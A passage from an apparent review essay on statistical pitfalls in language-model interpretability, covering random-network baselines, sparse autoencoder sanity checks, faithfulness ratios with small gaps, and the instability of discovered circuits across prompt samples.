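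To guard against that mistake, Méloux and colleagues set out a hypothesis test that works for any interpretability method:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and compute it for the trained network. Call it T.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each of them, including training a new probe, to get T₁, T₂, … T_B.
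4. Count the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks with Tᵢ ≥ T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The researchers used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

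They first applied the test to sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Training may still have added something, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and with only 20 random networks, one that scores well by chance is enough to make a layer fail the test.

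The results for grammar were more positive. Probes that identified each word's part of speech did best in the middle layers. Those layers still beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers no longer stood out when compared with the random networks. These layer-by-layer results need some caution because testing each of BERT's 12 layers at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study but on a smaller scale. A strict correction would require p to be at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which needs at least 239 random networks.

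In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how a Pythia model with 160 million parameters represented their names. This time the researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens (words or parts of words). Probes on the embeddings alone predicted location far better than chance. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on random layers above the same embeddings, so the later layers had also learned something about geography.

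A baseline that keeps the embeddings and randomises the layers tests whether the layers add anything to the embeddings, while one that randomises everything tests whether the model as a whole has learned anything relevant. Méloux and colleagues also mention shuffling the labels, but this is a much weaker check, because the words in the sentences do predict the labels and so the probe on the random BERT would probably pass.

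### Autoencoders trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first was the checkpoint from before training. For the second, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word never had the same vector twice.

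They then trained autoencoders on the models' layers and automatically scored 100 features from each. A language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

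In the random models, for example, one feature responded to the token "papers" and another to "trainers". A third responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this third feature as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", which sounds like an abstract concept a model might have learned.

Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on a single token. If pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in the texts that activate it most, the entropy is

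H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 2 for a feature that responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Descriptions tended to fit badly when a random model's feature responded to many tokens, and only the trained models had a group of such features that matched their descriptions.

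### Why random networks yield readable features

Part of the explanation is that random layers preserve much of the structure in their input. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

The directions have changed but z is the same, so an autoencoder can still find a few active features for each input. Language is well suited to this because most tokens appear in only a small share of texts.

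Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which may themselves create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two artificial datasets through a small random network, one built from a few active features at a time and the other made of plain Gaussian noise. The first dataset was much easier to reconstruct from a few features before passing through the network, but the difference was small afterwards. The researchers leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in language models. Their noise control kept all the trained weights and still scored near chance, which suggests that the scores require consistent token vectors.

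The scoring pipeline also explains part of the result. Single-token features are the easiest to describe and check, so they score well, and averaging hides the difference between them and abstract features. Suppose 70 of a trained model's 100 features are single-token and score 0.9, and the other 30 are abstract and score 0.8. The average is 0.87. A random model with 100 single-token features that all score 0.87 has the same average but no abstract features. Matching a random baseline on average therefore doesn't show that all of the trained model's features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders capture nothing beyond what random models contain.

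The score was also a poor guide to the quality of the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, autoencoders with very small dictionaries and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders more. In a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, automatic scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare, so sparse features of the input may not match them. A random network may be a much harder baseline to beat for language than for chess.

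### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model alone. Their baselines therefore test what training the autoencoder adds, and have no bearing on whether the language model learned anything. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions and another freezes the encoder at random weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

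In the main results, the baselines score close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures how well a probe classifies texts from that feature alone. Causal editing changes feature values to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language Parisians speak.

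These figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does equally well on all of them. The following results are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, one type of autoencoder, on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
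|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction made of 0.8 parts of its random starting direction and 0.6 parts of a perpendicular, learned direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the learned one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out such partial learning. When they tightened the constraint from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and sparse probing fell from 0.66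 to 0.64.

Both measures have weaknesses. The causal editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely higher. On layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so we can learn very little from their agreement there. In sparse probing, the researchers choose the best of 73,728 features for each concept. As they point out, some features in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance, like the cubes in the salmon's brain.

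Interpretability did suffer when the encoder was random, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the descriptions depend on. Across three layers in two language models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The trained autoencoders usually have an advantage, but it is often small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence of meaningful features.

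Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They generated vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Missing a feature that is almost never active barely increases reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

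When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Matching a random network to an algorithm

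Intervening on a network's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, but it does not always prevent these false findings. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm for a task and looks for its variables inside the network. For the indirect object task, the algorithm might record in one variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then output the other name. The researcher copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds this variable from one run into another and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

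That part is rarely a tidy set of units, so the researcher trains a reversible map φ that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. If h and h′ are the activations from the two runs, the intervention replaces h with

h* = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′))

Most studies only allow the map φ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also lets φ be a neural network with several layers. With such a φ, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of test cases, although they couldn't do the task.

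A transformer with random weights loses almost no information about its input. A powerful map can therefore identify the giver from the activations, then produce new activations that make the network output the right name. The map does the task, and the network only has to preserve the information and respond to the new activations.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm for its task. Méloux and colleagues cite this as a proof about random networks, but the proof assumes that the network already solves the task, so the evidence for random networks is experimental.

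Two findings suggest how to guard against the problem. First, the match no longer held when the test prompts used names that were absent from the map's training data, so the map had not captured a general mechanism. Second, linear maps were much less accurate on untrained models. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which began to learn the task around step 3,000, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's and approached 100% only at the end of training. It sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, though, which suggests that a linear map can also do some of the task.

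### Is non-identifiability the common root?

Méloux and colleagues attribute all these problems in AI interpretability, and the instability of circuits in trained models, to non-identifiability. When several explanations fit equally well, a method returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly under causal abstraction, each in more than one place. The network had learned its task perfectly, so the ambiguity wasn't caused by weakness. Comparing it with a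 random network wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity, because that comparison can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network.

The argument also applies well to Sutter and colleagues' results, because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit the network. It applies less well to the other cases. Méloux and colleagues themselves attribute the salmon result to a simple statistical oversight. Guided backpropagation gives one definite saliency map for each network and image, but very different networks can get almost the same one. Whether a probe can decode sentiment from a random BERT also has a definite answer, which is yes. The error is taking this as evidence of learning, and comparison with a random baseline corrects it.

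Heap and colleagues' result is mostly a measurement problem, since the average score hid a difference that showed up in the entropy of the same features. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest synthetic test, TopK recovered nearly every true feature, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other three types failed because of how they were built or trained. The argument is harder to dismiss for real activations, because no one knows the true features and, as Korznikov and colleagues note, problems of this kind can have several solutions.

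Non-identifiability therefore explains the failures of causal abstraction and the conflicting circuits well, but it does not explain everything that methods find in random networks. Non-identifiability also depends on which explanations the researcher allows. Restricting causal abstraction to linear maps rules out many of the spurious matches, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled justification for that restriction when a network might store information non-linearly.

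## What goes wrong when the model can barely do the task being explained?

A model that gets 30% of four-option questions right may have learned a few of the answers or none of them. Such low accuracy distorts causal analysis because it fills the set of correctly answered prompts with lucky guesses and shrinks the denominator researchers use to score a circuit.

### Correct answers without knowledge

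Analysts often study only the prompts a model answers correctly, assuming that whatever mechanism the model has for the task worked on those. *PRISM Edit* (2026), for example, traces how Llama-3-8B-Instruct recalls facts that change over time, using 500 facts that the model gets right.

The assumption is reasonable for an accurate model and poor for a weak one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options for the rest. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/n, and the share of its correct answers that reflect knowledge is

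k/a = (a − 1/n) / (a(1 − 1/n))

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, 30% accuracy means that it knows about 7 answers out of 100 and guesses about 23 of the others correctly. Only 22% of its correct answers then reflect knowledge, compared with about 96% for a model with 90% accuracy. An average over the weak model's correct answers therefore mostly describes how it guesses.

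Even the 22% may be too high. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested GPT-2 Small on four-option questions about the colours of objects. The model scored 30% when its highest-scoring option letter was taken as its answer. But the test had only 50 questions, so it got 15 right. Guessing would get 12.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so all 15 correct answers may have been luck.

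Real models don't guess evenly. If a model always answers "A", its accuracy is the share of questions where A is right. An analyst who keeps only its correct answers will study prompts where always answering "A" looks like ability.

A stricter filter helps with both problems. For one of the benchmark's two tracks, which looks for specific variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues keep an example only if the model also answers the altered versions of the prompt correctly. Suppose there is one altered version, the model guesses independently on the two versions, and it knows the answer to both whenever it knows the answer to one. The model with 30% accuracy then gets both versions right on 12.5% of the questions, and knowledge accounts for 53% of those instead of 22%. If the altered version moves the right answer to a different letter, a model that always answers "A" can't get both right.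 However, the filter leaves few examples, about six out of 50 in this case.

Analyzing only correct answers can also miss things the model knows. *Before the Word* (2026) reviews evidence that models hold information they fail to express. In one study it cites, by Biran and colleagues, models had to work out an unstated intermediate step, such as which country a person comes from, before answering. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the answers the models had got wrong. Some wrong answers may therefore come from a mechanism that works but finishes too late.

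### How guesses differ from recalled facts

Mixing guessing with knowing does harm mainly if the two involve different internal steps. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Here the corrupted run uses the same prompt, such as "Tokyo is the capital of", with random noise added to the vectors for "Tokyo". An activation's effect is how much restoring its original value raises the probability of the answer.

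Saynova and colleagues sorted completions by GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four groups. An answer counted as recall if it was correct, concerned a subject with many Wikipedia page views, came up for at least five wordings of the question and showed no sign of a shortcut. It counted as a guess if it came up for only one wording and the subject was obscure. For the third group, heuristics, they used invented people, such as one with a Korean-sounding name whom a model confidently placed in South Korea. The fourth group was ordinary text that didn't call for a fact.

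For recalled facts, the effect peaked at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the middle layers. MLPs are the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and Meng and colleagues had argued that models look up facts in these middle-layer MLPs. For guesses, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. In a second experiment on GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked the last token from reading the subject's tokens. This lowered the answer's probability by up to about 80% for recalled facts and 40% for guesses.

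They then mixed 330 recalled facts with 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average again peaked at the last token of the subject, although the heuristic answers and guesses, which made up 67% of the sample, didn't show this pattern clearly on their own. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that the model looks up facts in its middle layers, and would be wrong about most of the prompts. Recall is a larger share of this mixture than knowledge is of the correct answers at 30% accuracy. With less recall, the peak might disappear from the average, and the analyst would miss a real mechanism.

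The groups differ in more than how the model arrived at the answer. Guesses did not have to be correct, and several of the published examples are wrong, such as a claim that the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia. The study therefore compares recall with all guesses, right or wrong. A lucky guess presumably arises in the same way as an unlucky one, but the study doesn't test that. Confidence may also explain part of the difference. Among low-probability answers, the last token mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that causal tracing tends to locate facts more sharply when the model is confident about them.

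High accuracy would not remove the heuristic answers. Meng and colleagues' original conclusion rested on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues checked these and judged that the model might have answered 510 from surface cues, such as an Italian-sounding name in a question about citizenship. Only about 478 looked like real recall. They couldn't identify guesses, because the dataset has only one wording for each fact. The formula for k therefore counts anything better than guessing as "knowledge", including shortcuts that happen to work.

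### Dividing by a small gap

The second problem affects the score that researchers give a circuit. A common version of faithfulness is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Each term is usually an average logit difference. To get the circuit's score, the researcher runs the clean prompt but holds everything outside the circuit at its values from the corrupted prompt. The denominator is the gap between the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A ratio of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole gap, and 0 means it reproduces none.

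A model that can barely do the task usually has a small gap, so small errors in the measurements become large errors in the ratio. Suppose the circuit and full-model averages each have an independent sampling error of σ, and the corrupted average is known exactly. If the true ratio is r and the gap is g, the ratio's error is approximately

(σ/g) · √(1 + r²)

Suppose σ is 0.1 and r is 0.8. With a gap of 3.0, the error in r is about 0.04, so the analyst can be fairly confident that the circuit accounts for most of the model's preference. With a gap of 0.2, the error is about 0.64. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.1, which includes both a circuit that does nothing and one that doubles the model's preference. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the approximation assumes that the error is small compared with the gap. It may also be smaller if the analyst tests the circuit and the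 full model on the same prompts, since some of the errors then cancel. Matching the precision of the large-gap case would take about 225 times as many prompts, because the gap is 15 times smaller.

Small gaps cause problems for single prompts too, even in models that do the task well. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 Small has to match a verb to its subject. They then measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. Most prompts of one type had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while some larger circuits reached about 80.

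The extreme values usually came from prompts where the full model's gap was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues measured the plain difference between circuit and model, it tended to be smaller for those prompts. Dividing by such a small gap had made modest differences look enormous. They also found that when the gap is small, importance scores are spread more evenly over the network, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out relatively more of what matters. Part of the poor score therefore reflects a real shortfall in the circuit. Near-zero gaps were uncommon in their experiments but may be typical of a model that barely does the task.

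Averaging over prompts before dividing avoids the worst single-prompt values, but it doesn't help when the average gap is close to zero. Suppose a model has a gap of +3.0 on half of the prompts and −2.6 on the other half. Its average gap is 0.2, even though it responds strongly to every prompt. Méloux and colleagues found that the scores of individual components also vary between prompts.

A negative gap means that the model favours the right answer less on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Wu and colleagues saw this only in very rare cases, but some Pythia models answer below chance for part of their training. Suppose the gap is −0.2. A circuit whose own difference from the corrupted score is −0.16 gets a seemingly good ratio of 0.8 because it reproduces most of the model's preference for the wrong answer. A circuit that shifts the score by 0.2 towards the right answer gets −1,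 while one that shifts it by 0.4 towards the wrong answer gets 2. An analyst who picks the circuit with the highest ratio will therefore pick the one that favours the wrong answer most strongly.

An odd ratio doesn't always indicate a problem. On the indirect object task, one method that Mueller and colleagues tested found circuits in Gemma-2-2B whose faithfulness averaged about 3.2 across circuit sizes. The method had kept the components that favour the right answer and left out those that oppose it, so the circuits preferred the right name more strongly than the model does. Interpreting a ratio above 1 requires checking the size of the gap first.

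Researchers have several ways of dealing with small gaps:

- They can cap the ratio. Suppose the probability of a guess is 0.04 on the clean run, 0.03 on the noisy run and 0.05 after restoring one activation. The restored share is then 0.02/0.01, or 200%. Saynova and colleagues limit such values to between −1 and 1 so that they don't dominate the average. The capped value still counts as a full restoration, even though the probability changed by only two percentage points.
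- They can drop prompts with small gaps. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps only facts with a sufficient margin between the clean and noisy runs. The results then apply only to those facts, and a weak model may have few of them.
- They can report the difference between circuit and model without dividing. With errors of 0.1 in each, the difference has an error of about 0.14 whatever the gap. If the gap is 0.2, a perfect circuit and an empty one differ by only 0.2, so the measurement can hardly tell them apart, but at least the analyst can see this.

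I would prefer the last option for a weak model, with the gap reported next to it.

 

Faithfulness can mislead even when the gap is large. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructed pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The paper attributes this partly to the artificial context that patching creates around a circuit. It also compares circuits with the intact model answer by answer, counting a reproduced mistake as a success. This comparison suits weak models better because it needs no division, but it needs its own baseline. If a model nearly always answers "A", any circuit that does the same will agree with it on most answers.

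### Which models benchmarks include

Mueller and colleagues write that for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, a model should generally perform the task well, including on the altered prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on the same benchmark, sets the threshold at 75% accuracy for each pair of model and task.

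The same threshold allows more lucky guesses on tasks with fewer options. An accuracy of 75% implies that about 89% of correct answers reflect something better than guessing when there are four options, but only 67% when there are two, as in the indirect object task. This matters little here, because all four models choose the right name every time when picking between the two.

How researchers measure accuracy can matter more than the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B scores 100% on the indirect object task when it only has to rate the right name above the wrong one, but 71% when the right name must be its top choice among all possible words. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the colour questions falls from 30% to 6% under the stricter measure. The looser measure matches the logit difference better, while the stricter one is closer to what a user would see.

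A model that does well on the original prompts may do poorly on the altered ones. Qwen-2.5-0.5B answers every colour question correctly with the usual letters, but only 52% of them when random letters are used instead. Patching between those two kinds of prompt compares a task the model can do with one it often fails.

The benchmark's circuit track covers 11 of the 20 possible pairs of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task. GPT-2 Small is included only for the indirect object task. Qwen scores 73% on easy science questions and is excluded, while Gemma-2-2B scores 79% and is included. Other pairs are excluded because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, which makes the arithmetic task awkward to analyse.

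A threshold makes sense for a benchmark that compares methods, because a method shouldn't lose points for failing to find a mechanism that isn't there. But a benchmark with a threshold can't test which methods wrongly report a mechanism in a model that lacks one. It also leaves out models that do a task badly but better than chance, and these might have a partial mechanism. Mueller and colleagues suggest that later versions of their variable-finding track could try to explain failures.

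### What the model does instead

When a model can barely do a task, an analyst can still study what it does instead. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) gave GPT-2 models multiple-choice questions where "A" was always wrong. GPT-2 Large still answered "A" at least 97% of the time on each of five datasets, and GPT-2 Small did so between 32% and 63% of the time. These models do the indirect object task well when it is written as an ordinary sentence, but they showed the same preference for "A" when the researchers rewrote it as a choice between A and B.

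GPT-2 Large is poor at answering multiple-choice questions but very consistently picks "A". An analyst can study that preference by keeping all the prompts, whether the model answers them correctly or not, and measuring the score of "A" minus the score of another letter. The corrupted prompt also has to change. Moving the right answer to a different letter has little effect on a model that picks "A" regardless, so the measurement would be nearly the same on the original and corrupted prompts. Replacing the letters with numbers should change the output, and would also help show whether the model favors the letter "A" or whichever option comes first.

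Li and Gao looked for the source of the habit by converting the output of each part of the network directly into scores for words. Much of the habit came from the later MLPs. In GPT-2 Large, they found a vector in layer 34 that mainly promotes "A" and words beginning with it. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector they found promotes "a", "an" and "another", so part of the habit may come from how the model handles the English article "a".

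They then edited the vectors and reported an average accuracy of more than 70%. This is good evidence that the vectors contribute to the habit, but poor evidence that the models had known the answers. The evaluation used questions that the model had wrongly answered with "A", so any change away from "A" could only help. Their version of the indirect object task had two options and the right answer was always "B", so suppressing "A" would be enough for a perfect score. Another fix swaps the attention paid to "A" with the attention paid to the correct option, which requires knowing the correct option in advance.

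Errors are worth studying in stronger models too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues for testing a circuit on the prompts the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right. A circuit that gives the right answer where the full model fails may have captured a useful part of the computation, but it has missed whatever determined the model's actual choice. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for sparse autoencoder features shared by GPT-2 Small's mistakes on the indirect object task. Such a feature may only mark difficult prompts, so a researcher would still have to change it and see whether the mistakes go away.

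## How much does a circuit change when the same model is analysed again?

A frozen model doesn't change between analyses, so if two analyses return different circuits, the difference must come from the prompts, the method or its settings. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Researchers compute it from a limited sample of prompts, so it has a sampling error, which papers often leave out.

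### Where the noise enters

Automated circuit discovery usually takes four steps:

1. Score each connection on each prompt by activation patching.
2. To save time, approximate these scores instead of computing them exactly.
3. Average each connection's scores over the prompts.
4. Keep the connections with the largest averages, whether positive or negative, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

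GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections to score. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. The formula is

S(e) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · gₑ

where Mₑ(x) and Mₑ(x′) are the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient gₑ is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation, measured at the clean prompt. The approximation is only accurate if this rate stays about the same all the way from one activation to the other. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

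Méloux and colleagues compared exact scores with EAP scores in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue prompts such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean for exact scores (a coefficient of variation of about 0.5), but often larger than the mean for EAP scores.

The exact scores vary because a connection can matter more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. Even a perfectly regular mechanism can have a coefficient of variation of 1. For example, a connection that scores 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

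Méloux and colleagues conclude that such noisy scores make identifying a stable circuit from a finite sample precarious. But a circuit depends on average scores, and averaging removes much of the noise. The standard error, as a share of the average, is the coefficient of variation divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. If the coefficient is 1, the standard error is 10% of the average for 100 prompts and about 3% for 1,000.

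Most of the change comes from the cut-off in step 4. Suppose two connections are candidates for the last place in the circuit. Their true averages are 1.00 and 0.98, and each estimate has an independent error of 10%. The difference between the estimates has an error of about 0.14, so the weaker connection gets the higher estimate about 44% of the time. A connection with a true average of 2 would almost never fall below either of them. If many connections have averages near the cut-off, a new sample can replace a good part of the circuit even though no score has changed much. When one connection drops out, others that depended on it to reach the output drop out too.

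Using more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the approximation error. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG weighting every point between the two prompts equally, even though an activation may change little at some points and a lot at others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in three steps, and the gradients are 3, 0 and 3. The output changes by (0.1 × 3) + (0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 3) = 0.6, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 2, which gives a score of 2.

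Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts each time. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. A better approximation can therefore make circuits more repeatable without making them better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

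### Repeating the analysis on other prompts

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery with EAP-IG on bootstrap samples of one dataset, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They used the later-year task, the indirect object task and a subject-verb agreement task. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
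|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
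| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two equal-sized circuits with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. On the five rows with all three measurements, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse when compared on the same rows. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small seem to come from a circuit with only one connection, which leaves little room for disagreement. When the researchers switched to another variant of EAP, they got a circuit of 21 connections that didn't include the original connection.

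Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than generating new prompts does, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts, but new datasets have sampling noise too.

Repeated prompts don't explain the difference either. A bootstrap sample of n prompts leaves out any given prompt with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. The repeats make each sample's averages noisier, but the prompts that two samples share make them more alike. For a simple average these effects cancel, so two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size.

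The bootstrap and new-dataset conditions probably differ in some other way. For the indirect object task, the researchers used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator, so the two conditions may not contain the same kind or number of prompts. The quality of the circuits also suggests a difference, since Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits for this task gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

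Some of the unstable circuits don't work well. The Llama circuits for verb agreement gave a different output from the full model about three quarters of the time in both conditions. GPT-2 small's bootstrap circuits for the indirect object task are a fairer test of stability because their output differed from the model's only 11% of the time, but their average overlap was still only 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. Only the one-connection circuit in the table meets this standard.

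The threshold is much harder to reach for small circuits than for large ones. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71, while replacing one in a circuit of 100 lowers it only to 0.98. Many of the Llama circuits had fewer than 30 connections. The index also counts all connections equally, however important they are, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. I would report the circuit's size and its error next to the index, since a stable circuit can be trivial or wrong.

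Larger circuits can be stable as well as faithful. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits behind the concept of animacy, repeating the search in each model with three sets of prompts. The resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, and random circuits did not restore the models' performance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

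### Different sentences, different circuits

To see whether a model uses the same circuit for differently worded prompts, Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups.

A circuit found on one prompt can favour the wrong answer on another. In one pair, the first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second began "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 connections, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but the first prompt's circuit put the wrong form ahead by 0.22. Using the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt only lowered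 the right form's lead from 0.35 to 0.26.

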